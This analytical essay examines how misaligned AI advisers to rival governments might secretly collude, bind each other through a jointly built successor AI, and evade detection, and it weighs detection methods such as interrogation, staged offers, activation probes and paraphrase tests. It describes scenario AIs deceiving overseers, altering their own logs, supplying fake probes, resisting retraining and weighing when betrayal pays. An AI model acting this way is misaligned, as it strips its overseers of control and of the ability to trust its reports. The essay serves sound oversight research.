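The example may overstate how much the risk of discovery deters a pact, because a misaligned AI that refuses the pact can still be caught. If humans had a 30 per cent chance of discovering and stopping both AIs even without a pact, the limit on q would rise from 50 to 65 per cent. The pact might even make the AIs less likely to be caught, since each would stop looking for evidence against the other.

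Two AIs can also miss a deal that would suit both. If Agent-5 believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning and DeepCent-2 believed it had a 40 per cent chance, together they would demand 110 per cent of what they were dividing. Fearon points out that rivals could in principle correct such mistakes by talking, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength. AIs might estimate each other's strength better than generals do. However, they would have no past wars between AIs to learn from, and DeepCent-2 would be foolish to reveal its weaknesses to Agent-5.

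### Would superintelligences side with each other?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), expects such deals to be the normal outcome. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. He thinks that in a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that all want different things, the natural result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". In his view, humans are left out because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they cannot tell which promises it will keep.

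He also thinks that humans will fail if they set such AIs to check one another. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through, provided the checker can verify the commitment. Or it can hide in the design the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between them. The second method is very close to Consensus-1.

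Both AIs in this example work for the same humans, unlike advisers to rival governments. Such advisers would find a secret deal harder to make, because DeepCent-2 never sees Agent-5's code, whereas the checker in this example sees the whole design. But their governments distrust each other and share little information, which could make collusion easier.

AIs with different goals could still gain from a pact, because the bargaining model requires only that both sides lose by fighting. An AI that wants to make staples and one that wants to make paperclips would compete for the same metal, but each would still rather have half the universe than an even chance of being destroyed. They would have nothing to trade only if their goals were exact opposites, so that anything good for one was equally bad for the other.

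A reader of the post *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, which makes a similar case, compares humanity to the leader of a poor country who tries to play two exploitative industrial powers off against each other. The two powers communicate better with each other than with the leader and quickly see through the plan. The analogy leaves out that when governments first relied on AI advisers, they would still own the datacentres and most of the weapons, and could switch an adviser off. Yudkowsky's argument is also about AIs that can reason about each other's code, which the first systems to advise a president may not be able to do.

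Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that humans can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. He proposes that humans choose between plans from several different models instead of trusting one powerful AI. Other models would criticise the plans, and others would carry them out in small steps. One honest critic could expose a bad plan, so a conspiracy would have to include every critic. Many of the models would answer single questions with no memory of earlier ones, which would make it hard for them to build a relationship or return a favour.

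Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier. The right-hand column applies them to the scenarios of rival advisers:

| Collusion is easier when | Two advisers to rival governments |
|---|---|
| There are few participants | There are only two |
| It works even if some refuse to join | No: either AI can ruin the pact |
| The participants are similar | Possibly, if they have shared ancestry |
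| They can communicate freely | Only if they find a hidden channel |
| They make repeated decisions and can see the results | Yes, over months of talks and rearmament |
| They all know that these conditions hold | Probably, once they are in contact |

A pact between two advisers is among the easier kinds of collusion by Drexler's criteria. He explains how a government could organise its AIs to make collusion difficult, but each government in the scenarios does nearly the opposite, relying mainly on one system that remembers past conversations and advises almost all of its important decision-makers.

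Drexler's remedy would also be harder to apply than the list suggests. Models trained on much the same text may be less diverse than they appear from their names, and a government in an arms race may be unwilling to use a second-best model just because it is different. Whether adding more AIs helps depends on how many conspirators a plot needs. A few colonels may be enough for a coup, so a dictator may prefer a small inner circle, where a plotter has fewer potential allies. But a plot that every critic has to join becomes more fragile with each critic added.

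### Serving, informing or bargaining with humans

Instead of joining the pact, a misaligned adviser could fight the other AI, expose it, serve its own government honestly, or ask the humans for a deal. In the worked example, the Nash split gives DeepCent's AI 31 per cent of everything. A 20 per cent risk of discovery reduces the pact's value to about 25 per cent (0.8 × 31), so an alternative must be worth more than that to be better for DeepCent's AI.

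An AI would do better to serve its government honestly if its goals were modest or close to the government's. If it only wanted to keep running and do interesting research, an ordinary government job might give it 90 per cent of what it could get by ruling the world, with very little risk. DeepCent-2 also wants to do research, but throughout space, forever, and no government job would give it a quarter of that. An adviser would also have less reason to stay loyal if it expected its developers to replace it soon with a model that had different goals.

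For informing on Agent-5 to work, DeepCent-2 would need Beijing to believe it, Washington to believe Beijing, and Washington to shut Agent-5 down. DeepCent-2 would also have to survive Beijing's suspicion that it was misaligned too. If each of these four steps had a 70 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed about 24 per cent of the time, and DeepCent-2 would still have to get what it wanted from the Chinese government. On these numbers, the pact is slightly better than informing. Informing becomes more attractive if the two governments trust each other's evidence, or if they reward an AI that comes forward.

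The ability to inform on Agent-5 would get DeepCent-2 better terms in a pact, even if it never used it. Suppose the threat of exposure cut Agent-5's chance of winning a fight from 40 to 20 per cent and raised DeepCent-2's from 10 to 30 per cent. If there were no risk of the pact being discovered, the Nash split would change from 65/35 in Agent-5's favour to 55/45 in DeepCent-2's.

The third alternative is a bargain with the humans. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 considers asking them for a share of future resources instead of taking over. A government should be willing to offer one of the AIs a great deal to refuse the pact, because part of what the AIs would gain from peace is a future that humans might otherwise have kept. What two states destroy in a war is lost to everyone, but if two AIs destroy each other, people may survive and keep control.

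Goldstein gives several reasons why a bargain between humans and an AI might fail. Humans find AI capabilities hard to measure and AI reasoning hard to interpret, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who would win a conflict. AI systems may also improve suddenly. An AI that accepted modest terms this year could then demand better ones next year, and the humans would know this when they signed. An adviser would also have to admit first that it was misaligned, and its government might use the confession and then delete the adviser. DeepCent-2 runs far less risk when it makes the same admission to Safer-4.

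The same sudden improvements could spoil a deal between AIs. If DeepCent-2 expects Agent-5 to be twice as strong in six months, it needs terms that will still hold then. Goldstein suggests limiting increases in AI capabilities and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, perhaps through citizenship or a democratic state of their own. Goldstein intends these proposals to prevent war between AIs and humans. They would also make a secret pact less tempting by giving AIs a legal way to get some of what they want, though they would do little to satisfy an AI that wanted most of the universe.

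### Why a loyal adviser might bargain too

An AI that wants only what its government wants gains nothing from a private share of space, but it may still want to avoid a war. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that powerful AI systems could fail to reach agreement, with catastrophic results, even if each were aligned with its principal. Two perfectly loyal advisers could lead their countries into a war if each overestimated its own side's chances.

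Even a loyal adviser may have reason to negotiate with an AI it knows to be misaligned, as Safer-4 and Elara-3 do. If DeepCent-2 controls missiles that could kill millions of Americans, a loyal American adviser serves its government by finding out what DeepCent-2 would accept in exchange for not firing them. It should report the offer and let the President decide, because he may prefer to warn Beijing. A warning makes more sense if Chinese leaders are likely to believe it and can still shut their AI down. If they would dismiss the warning, or have already lost control of their AI, a deal with DeepCent-2 may be the only way to prevent a war.

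A loyal adviser can also make a bad bargain. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their own chance of takeover at 10 per cent, so any secure share of space above about 10 per cent should have been better for them than fighting. Elara-3 let them have 75 per cent to avoid a war, presumably without knowing their private estimate. They would have had good reason to exaggerate their chances.

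## How two AIs that distrust each other could bind themselves

A deal that suits both AIs when they make it may not suit them a year later. In his commentary on the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Steven describes the best policy for each misaligned AI as "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". Each AI can work out that its partner has the same policy. Two companies in this position would sign a contract and rely on the courts to enforce it, but no court has authority over Agent-5 and DeepCent-2.

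The lottery that Gatlen proposed would need enforcement. The loser is supposed to accept deletion, but it would do better to fight, because even DeepCent's AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Both AIs know this before they draw, so without enforcement the lottery changes nothing. Gatlen himself asks how either AI could ensure the other's deletion without gaining the power to strike first. The loser might also have hidden a copy of itself.

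### Staying dependent on each other

Agent-4 and Deep-1 solve the problem for a while by making themselves useful to each other. In October 2027 they form a partnership that Steven likens to a corporate merger, and hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs work together throughout DeepCent's research. Agent-4 contributes ideas that make Deep-1 far more intelligent, and Deep-1 contributes computing power and the trust of DeepCent's staff. Without the other, each would probably end up powerless compared with the United States. Neither has to trust the other's promises, because both would lose by breaking them.

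Deep-2 could abandon Agent-4 when DeepCent freezes Agent-4's copies, but within weeks a dozen governments are hosting Agent-4, and it is worth having as an ally again.

This kind of bond lasts only as long as the balance of power. If Agent-5 had agreed to a 65 per cent share, it would gain by breaking the pact as soon as its chance of winning alone passed 65 per cent. Its partner could foresee this and might attack first.

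In the race ending of AI 2027, only mutual dependence could hold the pact together during its first year, and the balance of power is shifting fast. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman early in 2028. By the middle of the year, Agent-5's copies have done about a century of thinking and working in six months. DeepCent-2 can still threaten to expose Agent-5, but that threat weakens as Agent-5 gains control of more weapons and officials.

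The three AIs in the 2026 scenario face the same difficulty in December. Elara-3 could soon become superintelligent and defeat the other two. It is less likely, but the other two could acquire a decisive weapon first. All three need an arrangement that will still hold after one of them has become much stronger.

### A successor and the chips that run it

The two AIs could bind themselves through Consensus-1, an AI built to follow a treaty between them. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that anyone who could reliably make a superintelligent AI follow a company's written rules could make one follow a treaty instead. Nobody can do this today, so the scenario assumes that the AIs have solved a problem their developers could not. The race ending gives some support for this assumption, because Agent-4 has already designed Agent-5 to serve Agent-4.

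Consensus-1 must put enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. Steven compares it to a government that people accept as stronger than any of them because they fear that their neighbours will rob them. The two AIs also get to write Consensus-1's goals before they hand over power.

The two AIs would gain little if either side could switch Consensus-1 off and restart its old AI, so they also design chips that will not run the old AIs. An appendix to AI 2027 describes a similar design for a treaty between governments. Each chip is sealed in a box with a device that checks whether the chip's work complies with the treaty. Both sides help design the boxes and supervise their installation, and inspectors return regularly to check for tampering.

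AI 2027 is not quite consistent about what these chips allow. In July 2028 the plan is for hardware that can run only Consensus-1, but in August the factories start making chips for any AI that complies with the treaty. Copies of Safer-4 are still working in government that October. If the old AIs survive under supervision, Consensus-1's role is closer to policing them than replacing them.

Each country swaps its chips gradually and at the same pace, so that both finish at about the same time and neither gets a chance to cheat. They replace the most important chips first. They don't have to find every old chip, because a large enough majority of new ones will make an attack on the other country hopeless.

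### Cheating when the swap is 30 per cent complete

Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a country that breaks the treaty when both sides have replaced 30 per cent of their chips. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power. The cheating country can count on the 70 units that still run its old AI. Its other 30 units run Consensus-1, which has to defend the treaty, so they oppose it along with all 100 of the other country's units, leaving it outnumbered by 130 to 70.

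The example works less well if the cheat is the stronger country. OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent in the slowdown ending, so suppose the United States has 500 units and China has 100. With 30 per cent replaced, the United States would still have 350 units against 250 (150 of its own, plus China's 100):

| Share replaced on both sides | Cheat against the rest, equal countries | Cheat against the rest, cheat five times as strong |
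|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 to 100 | 500 to 100 |
| 10% | 90 to 110 | 450 to 150 |
| 30% | 70 to 130 | 350 to 250 |
| 40% | 60 to 140 | 300 to 300 |
| 50% | 50 to 150 | 250 to 350 |

For a country k times as strong as its rival, the two sides are level when the share of chips replaced reaches (k − 1)/2k. This share is 40 per cent when k is 5 and never exceeds 50 per cent, because at 50 per cent the cheat's new chips alone match its old ones. Until the sides are level, replacing chips at the same pace leaves the weaker country exposed, so it would do better to insist that the stronger one go first.

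Computing power is a crude measure of strength. A chip that handles hospital bills is no use in a war, and soldiers could cut the electricity to a building where Consensus-1 was running. Starting with the most important chips helps, presumably because those run the weapons, the factories and the power grid.

A country could also cheat by hiding some data centres and waiting. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of computing power, and one hides 5 and lets Consensus-1 take over its other 95. If it breaks the treaty openly, it has 5 units against Consensus-1's 195. If it works in secret, it falls behind, since Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a cluster with 5 per cent of the former computing power could do AI research only about 5 per cent as fast. The treaty also requires Consensus-1, which now runs on most of the cheating country's own computers, to search for the hidden site.

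Hidden chips are more dangerous before the new ones are ready. During the shutdown in the 2026 scenario, intelligence agencies hope that no more than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power is hidden, but even that would be half as much as the 10 per cent still running. Since the signatories have also cut cables to stop the visible chips from training new models, a hidden site might be the only place where anyone could train one. Biological weapons are even harder to police because they need little computing power, and the United States has to mount a huge surveillance effort to make sure Agent-4 isn't adding to its stock.

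### Programs that read each other

Some theorists think that AIs could make binding agreements without any of this hardware, because they can read each other's code. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Here two AIs each choose whether to keep a pact or betray it, and the numbers show what each choice is worth to them:

| | B keeps the pact | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pact** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
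| **A betrays** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by betraying, and the same is true for B. Both therefore betray and get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose both submit a program that keeps the pact if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. The two programs match, so both players get 2. If A submits anything else, B's program betrays, which leaves A with at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so they can cooperate in a single round without trust or a court. Tennenholtz proved that the same method can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried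 to minimize its payoff. For two AIs, this includes any split that both prefer to a fight.

This program's weakness is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the other program betray it. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 come from different companies, so they would never match.

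*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison with a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. They can't find out by running each other's code, because each run would start another and the process would never end.

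The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can show that a certain statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove that statement. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

1. Suppose a proof of the statement exists.
2. FairBot looks for exactly this proof, so it finds it and cooperates.
3. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and the proof system can establish this much from FairBot's code.
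4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement itself. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A real program must stop searching for a proof at some point, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the limit on proof length is high enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run each other's code instead. One way to keep these programs from simulating each other forever is to have each one occasionally cooperate without running the other.

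These programs are a few lines long, and their text states when they will cooperate. A neural network is harder to check, because no single weight means "keep the treaty". Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that OpenBrain can write rules and train an AI on them, but cannot check whether the training worked. The AI might be following the rules only for now, or might drop them in a situation unlike its training. An AI reading its rival's weights would face the same difficulty, unless it had much better methods than people have. Superhuman AIs might have such methods. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read networks before the humans shut it down.

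Each AI also has to know that the code it reads is the code its partner will run. Tennenholtz assumes a shared computer that runs both programs exactly as the players submitted them. Two rival states have no such computer, so DeepCent-2 could show Safer-4 one set of weights while running another. The treaty chips are an attempt to build the trustworthy computer that Tennenholtz assumes.

### Merging instead of trading

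Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, suggested a way round this in *trade or merge?* (2008). Dai compares two AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain over terms and enforce contracts for as long as they deal with each other. A merger avoids much of that, but large companies are hard to run because their employees have their own interests. AIs could merge without this drawback by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI while they built it, which Dai thinks is much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

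Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, and argued that merging could let AIs coordinate far more easily than humans can. AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on such laws to protect them. Dai also saw a disadvantage for AIs that let humans shut them down or change them, because they may be unable to merge with AIs that do not.

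In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 takes orders from the Oversight Committee. DeepCent-2 would be unlikely to give up its power to a successor that the White House could retrain soon afterward, and the successor, Consensus-1, puts the treaty above all later orders. So even the government with the loyal adviser has to surrender some control over its AI to get the deal.

A weighted average of the two AIs' goals can also leave one of them with nothing. Suppose one AI wants staples and the other wants paperclips, and their successor values a staple at 0.65 and a paperclip at 0.35. If both take the same amount of metal, the successor will make only staples, because every gram is worth more as staples. The AI that wanted paperclips thought it had bargained for about a third of the universe but gets none. To be safe, it should insist on a rule that divides up the territory. The slowdown ending and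 the 2026 scenario both use such a rule, while in the race ending Consensus-1 inherits a mixture of its parents' goals.

### Could they build it?

Gatlen worries that DeepCent's AI could not tell whether the far more capable Agent-5 had rigged their successor. He compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car offer less for every car, and owners of good ones may then refuse to sell. DeepCent's AI might likewise demand more than Agent-5 would agree to give.

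The weaker AI may accept a lot of doubt, though. It should still take a 35 per cent share unless it thinks the chance of a rigged successor is above about 71 per cent, the same limit as for the risk of discovery. Agent-5 could also let it design the most sensitive parts, since a stronger AI should find it easier to check a weaker one's work than the reverse. AI 2027 also assumes that an AI can sometimes check a more capable one, as Safer-2 can follow Safer-3's thoughts when humans no longer can. But this may be harder with Agent-5, which, unlike Safer-3, might be trying to deceive the AI checking it.

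Gatlen also thinks that a model's values are too tangled with the rest of its network to be transplanted into another. He sees about a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99 per cent accuracy, though he describes such figures as intuition. This is a serious problem for the race ending, but less so for a successor that only enforces a boundary, because a treaty can give Deep-2 half of space without describing what Deep-2 wants to do there. The AIs would still have to make their successor care about the boundary, and in the 2026 scenario they are only fairly sure that they have done so.

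The third difficulty is that joint design work could take months, during which the humans could become suspicious or someone else could build a stronger AI. The public treaty helps the AIs a great deal because it gives them an official reason to work together. In the 2026 scenario, it also bans AI research until Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's chips, though the treaty has to survive until then.

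Binding therefore seems most plausible once both governments have agreed to pay for it. It is least plausible in the first year of the pact in the race ending, when Agent-5 is pulling ahead and the two AIs have no treaty to work under.

### Why the governments get no protection

In the race ending, the humans approve a successor designed jointly by Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, under the slogan "trust, but verify". Each AI can catch the other's tricks, but it checks the design for itself, not on its government's behalf. Neither has any reason to object to a clause that harms only humans, so their checks don't ensure that the successor is fair to both countries.

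Inspectors can check which file the chips run, but not what goals it contains. Sealed hardware then prevents changes to the file, including to anything the AIs have hidden there. The features that make Consensus-1 a good commitment device for the AIs also make it dangerous for the governments, which cannot retrain it if they later discover the deception.

Barasz and colleagues describe a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against any program that cooperates with everyone, because it loses nothing by doing so. A government that signs whatever its adviser recommends, without being able to read the design, is in much the same position as the program that always cooperates.

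A government that discovered the secret deal halfway through the swap would also be much weaker than the earlier calculation suggests. A country that breaks the treaty with 30 per cent of its chips replaced is supposed to control the other 70 per cent. If Beijing broke the treaty then, those chips would be running DeepCent-2, which is a party to the secret deal.

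## What one government could find out about its own adviser

Every version of the scenario depends on at least one government missing the pact until it is too late to stop it. Without its rival's help, a government can read its own adviser's logs, copy the adviser's weights, question the copies and control what each copy knows. It can do none of this to the rival's adviser. The main difficulty in checking its own adviser is that collusion is presumably rare, so a positive test result is much weaker evidence than it looks.

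### What a positive result is worth

Suppose 2 per cent of advisers collude, and a test catches 90 per cent of colluders but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest advisers. Among 1,000 advisers, the test would flag 18 of the 20 colluders and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged advisers, or about 27 per cent, would be colluding, so a government that shut down its adviser on this evidence would probably be shutting down an honest one.

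A second test of the same accuracy would flag about 16 of those 18 colluders again, but only two or three of the 49 honest advisers. An adviser that failed both would be about 87 per cent likely to be colluding. These figures assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If the same AI built both, an honest adviser with some odd habit may fail them for the same reason. At worst, the second test flags the same 67 advisers and the likelihood of collusion stays at 27 per cent. If the adviser itself built the tests, neither result is strong evidence.

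The conclusion depends as much on officials' initial estimate as on the test. If they already had reason to put the chance of collusion at 30 per cent, a single positive result would raise it to about 89 per cent.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An honest adviser that took this test every week would have a 93 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year, if each week's result were independent. People start to ignore a test that gives so many false alarms. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a note that the AI companies in their AI 2027 scenario already had lie detectors before the crisis over Agent-4, but ignored them for this reason.

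### Questioning copies separately

OpenBrain gets a usable lie detector only after the vote to slow down. It locks the shared memory of Agent-4's half a million copies, so they have to message each other in English over Slack. Copies that lied earlier now have to invent new lies to maintain the old ones. Weaker models, fast enough to read every message, look for these lies, and the researchers train a new detector on the lies these models find.

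The researchers also bring in several dozen outside experts to question isolated copies of Agent-4. They ask frozen versions of the model, from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, the same questions until the details of their stories conflict. With the help of the new lie detector, they work out that Agent-4 was hiding its progress in reading neural networks so that it could use that progress to make its successor loyal to itself.

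Investigators would question copies of the adviser separately and look for contradictions between their answers, as police do with suspects. Copies of one model should be much better than human suspects at guessing what the others will say, so investigators may need to ask many questions. If two copies invented the same answer 90 per cent of the time, they would get through ten questions without a contradiction in about 35 per cent of cases, but through 50 questions in only 0.5 per cent. Nearly two in three pairs of honest copies would also contradict each other at least once in 50 questions, even if they agreed 98 per cent of the time. Investigators would therefore have to compare the rate of contradictions with the rate on equally hard questions about something harmless.

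A high rate would show that the adviser is hiding something, but not that it has a partner. Agent-4, for example, has a secret that has nothing to do with China. To look for signs of a partner, officials could compare the adviser with a version from before the first contact, which predates any pact. If the June version advised against a joint successor and the August version recommended one after reading the same documents, officials would want to know what had changed. The cause might be innocent, such as a routine model update. And officials would learn nothing from the comparison if the June version would already have supported such a deal.

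### Second opinions

A government could also give the same documents to a model from another developer and compare the advice. If the two disagreed, officials would know where to look, but not which model was wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the models are unlikely to make the same mistake. It means very little if the adviser wrote the intelligence summary that both models read, so the second model should work from the raw reports.

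AI models are poor at detecting collusion when they can only read what the suspects write. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to push the option that the evidence did not support. Two AI judges read the public discussion before the vote. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of committees without collusion, one judge caught 10 per cent of the attempts and the other 25 per cent. A more capable judge might not do much better, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder publicly argued before the vote for the option they had been told to push.

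A second model would have more to go on if it could examine the adviser's memory and internal workings as well as its words.

### Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Elara-3 and Agent-4 have this kind of access when they test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. The President's order covers both AIs because officials cannot be sure the examiner is loyal either. They decode each other's memories, set each other realistic tasks while watching for sabotage, and search each other's networks for signs of deception. Humans could not have designed some of these tests on their own.

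Earlier evidence pointed to Agent-4's guilt, but the officials are still unsure, partly because Agent-4 altered its own logs before the tests began. The logs contain no decisive proof against it and no trace of its part in the theft of its weights. Agent-4 adds to the doubt by drawing attention to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's record. Each AI gives the human scientists an expert opinion that incriminates the other, and the scientists cannot fully follow either opinion.

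If officials trust both examiners equally, mutual accusations don't show which AI is disloyal. A loyal examiner accuses the other AI because it is guilty, and a disloyal one does so to save itself. The officials need evidence they can check for themselves. Steven, the scenario's author, thinks the truth has an advantage because false stories contain inconsistencies. This is a good reason to ask each AI for claims that humans can verify instead of a verdict, and to store the logs where no adviser can edit them. But finding inconsistencies takes time, and these tests last only a week, though Elara-3 does look more and more trustworthy as testing continues into November.

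By then the White House has shut Agent-4 down. The experts have concluded that a misaligned model this capable could probably resist retraining, so the government cannot keep Agent-4 and fix it later. A government without a replacement like Elara-3 might prefer to believe whichever report cleared its only adviser.

### Staging an approach

A government could send its adviser an offer to collude that seems to come from the rival's adviser, and see whether its adviser reports it. Some police forces test their officers similarly by having a stranger hand in a wallet full of cash. Secretly accepting the offer would show that the adviser was willing to collude, though not that it had already done so. If the adviser neither accepted nor reported the offer, the result would be harder to interpret, because the adviser may have missed the offer or dismissed it as noise.

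If a government tested one copy of its adviser with a forged invitation to collude, it would also learn little about the thousands of other copies. In one experiment, Mohsin and Rahman invited agents to collude and told them the decision was theirs. Of these, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused, although all ran on the same model, Qwen3-14B. The invitation was part of the agents' instructions, so some may have joined out of obedience. An adviser might likewise answer a forged message because it thought its own officials wanted it to.

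A capable but disloyal adviser may report a forged offer only because it suspects a trap. The test would then fail to reveal its disloyalty, but could still deter it from colluding. Suppose a secret deal is worth 25 to the adviser, honest service is worth 10, and answering a forged offer is worth nothing because the government deletes the adviser. It should then answer only if it thinks the offer is more than 40 per cent likely to be genuine (10 ÷ 25). Genuine offers are presumably very rare, so a few forged ones a year might be enough to keep the probability below that threshold. A real partner would have to prove that its offer was genuine, which would take more messages and give the government more chances to notice.

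Officials would have to plan all this without the adviser's help, which is difficult if it drafts their messages and guards their networks. They would also have to tell the leaders who receive its reports that the offer is forged. A president who thought it was real would conclude that the rival had lost control of its AI, and might act on that.

### Arguments missing from past advice

An AI adviser can steer a government without lying, by leaving out arguments against the course it prefers. To check for this, reviewers could look at past decisions, list the arguments a competent adviser should have raised, and count the ones the AI left out. They would then compare how often it left out arguments that went against its own interests, such as reasons to keep humans in charge of weapons, with how often it left out arguments that didn't affect its interests.

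If the adviser left out 20 of 100 neutral arguments but 40 of 100 that went against its interests, a gap that large would occur by chance well under 1 per cent of the time. With only 30 arguments of each kind and the same percentages, it would occur about one time in ten. A government would therefore need a long record of decisions, which it might not have if it adopted the adviser only a few months ago.

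Even a clear gap would show only that the advice leaned towards the AI's interests. The adviser might have done the same without colluding with a rival's adviser, or it might have learned to leave out what its leaders disliked hearing. The reviewers also have to think of the missing arguments themselves, and some may rest on facts that only the adviser knows.

This kind of audit is harder in diplomacy than in a laboratory, because nobody can measure how far a treaty fell short of the best one available. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion between AI agents, analyses messages and actions together and starts from an explicit shared objective, so auditors can measure how far the group fell short of it.

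### Reading the adviser's activations

While a model writes, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. Researchers train it on examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, then run it on new cases. Both steps require access to the model's activations, so a government could use a probe on its own adviser but not on the rival's.

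In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores. They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on a new task, a blackjack game in which colluders passed information about the cards through public signals. On each of four models, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random colluding group above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet, which saw only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding games even after the researchers showed it examples from the probes' training data.

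The researchers had told the agents in these games to collude. The probes transferred only partly to other teams' experiments in which agents colluded without being told to, which is the kind of collusion a government would worry about.

Mohsin and Rahman found a further reason to doubt the near-perfect scores. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe trained by the published method could not tell the refusers from the colluders, scoring 0.46. A new probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing.

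A disloyal adviser would have no such instruction, because its goals would come from its training. Another of their experiments is closer to this case, because it used agents trained to collude, with no mention of that goal in any prompt. The better probe still ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly, at 0.995. But at the same alarm threshold as before, it also raised false alarms in 21 to 28 per cent of the runs without such agents. Another probe, trained on agents that had freely chosen to join or refuse, raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the colluding runs.

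The false alarms matter more to a government than the ranking score does. The last column of this table shows what an alarm would be worth if 2 per cent of groups were colluding:

| Detector | Collusion caught | False alarms | Chance that a flagged group is colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two AI judges | 25% | 1% | 34% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% | 1% | 48% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% | 1% | 64% |
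| The same probe, with the goal trained into the weights | 100% | 21–28% | 7–9% |

A change of task also causes more false alarms. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe trained with refusers between committee votes and code reviews, its false alarms rose from 1 per cent to between 2.5 and 4 per cent. They recommend resetting the alarm using honest examples from the new task, a method that requires no examples of collusion. But a government has to know that its examples are honest, and it cannot assume this about past work by an adviser it suspects.

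The probe did no better than chance on another team's recordings of agents that colluded without being told to. A simple program that counted words scored 0.89, because those agents had discussed their plans openly. The agents in Mohsin and Rahman's own experiments all ran on fairly small models, with 14 to 32 billion weights. A far more capable adviser might be easier or harder to read. People would also have to build the probe themselves, since Agent-5 in AI 2027 gives its overseers a fake one.

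### Rewording the rival's messages

Officials could also test how their adviser reacts to the exact wording of the rival's texts. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) presents a way to do this from logs alone. If a message contains a private code, paraphrasing the message should change what the intended partner does, but not what an uninvolved reader does. The method replays the partner's recorded prompt with the original message and then with a paraphrase, and does the same with a fresh copy of the model that lacks the partner's secret instructions and notes.

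Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers. The measure runs from 0, where rewording makes no difference to an agent's choices, to 1, where it changes them completely. When two sellers shared a code, the partner reacted to rewording more strongly than the outsider did, by 0.48 to 0.59. Without a code, the gap stayed close to zero, even when the two sellers shared their profits or one of them openly announced what she would do. An AI monitor that read messages from only one of these two sellers found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody was colluding.

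Comparing the adviser with an outsider, such as a fresh copy, would be useful in diplomacy because honest advisers also care about exact wording. Changing "shall" to "may" in a draft treaty should change the recommendations of both the adviser and the fresh copy. If only the adviser reacted, that would suggest it was using a convention it had not told its government about. Unlike a contradiction or a slanted memo, that difference would be direct evidence that the adviser had a partner, and it would identify the message.

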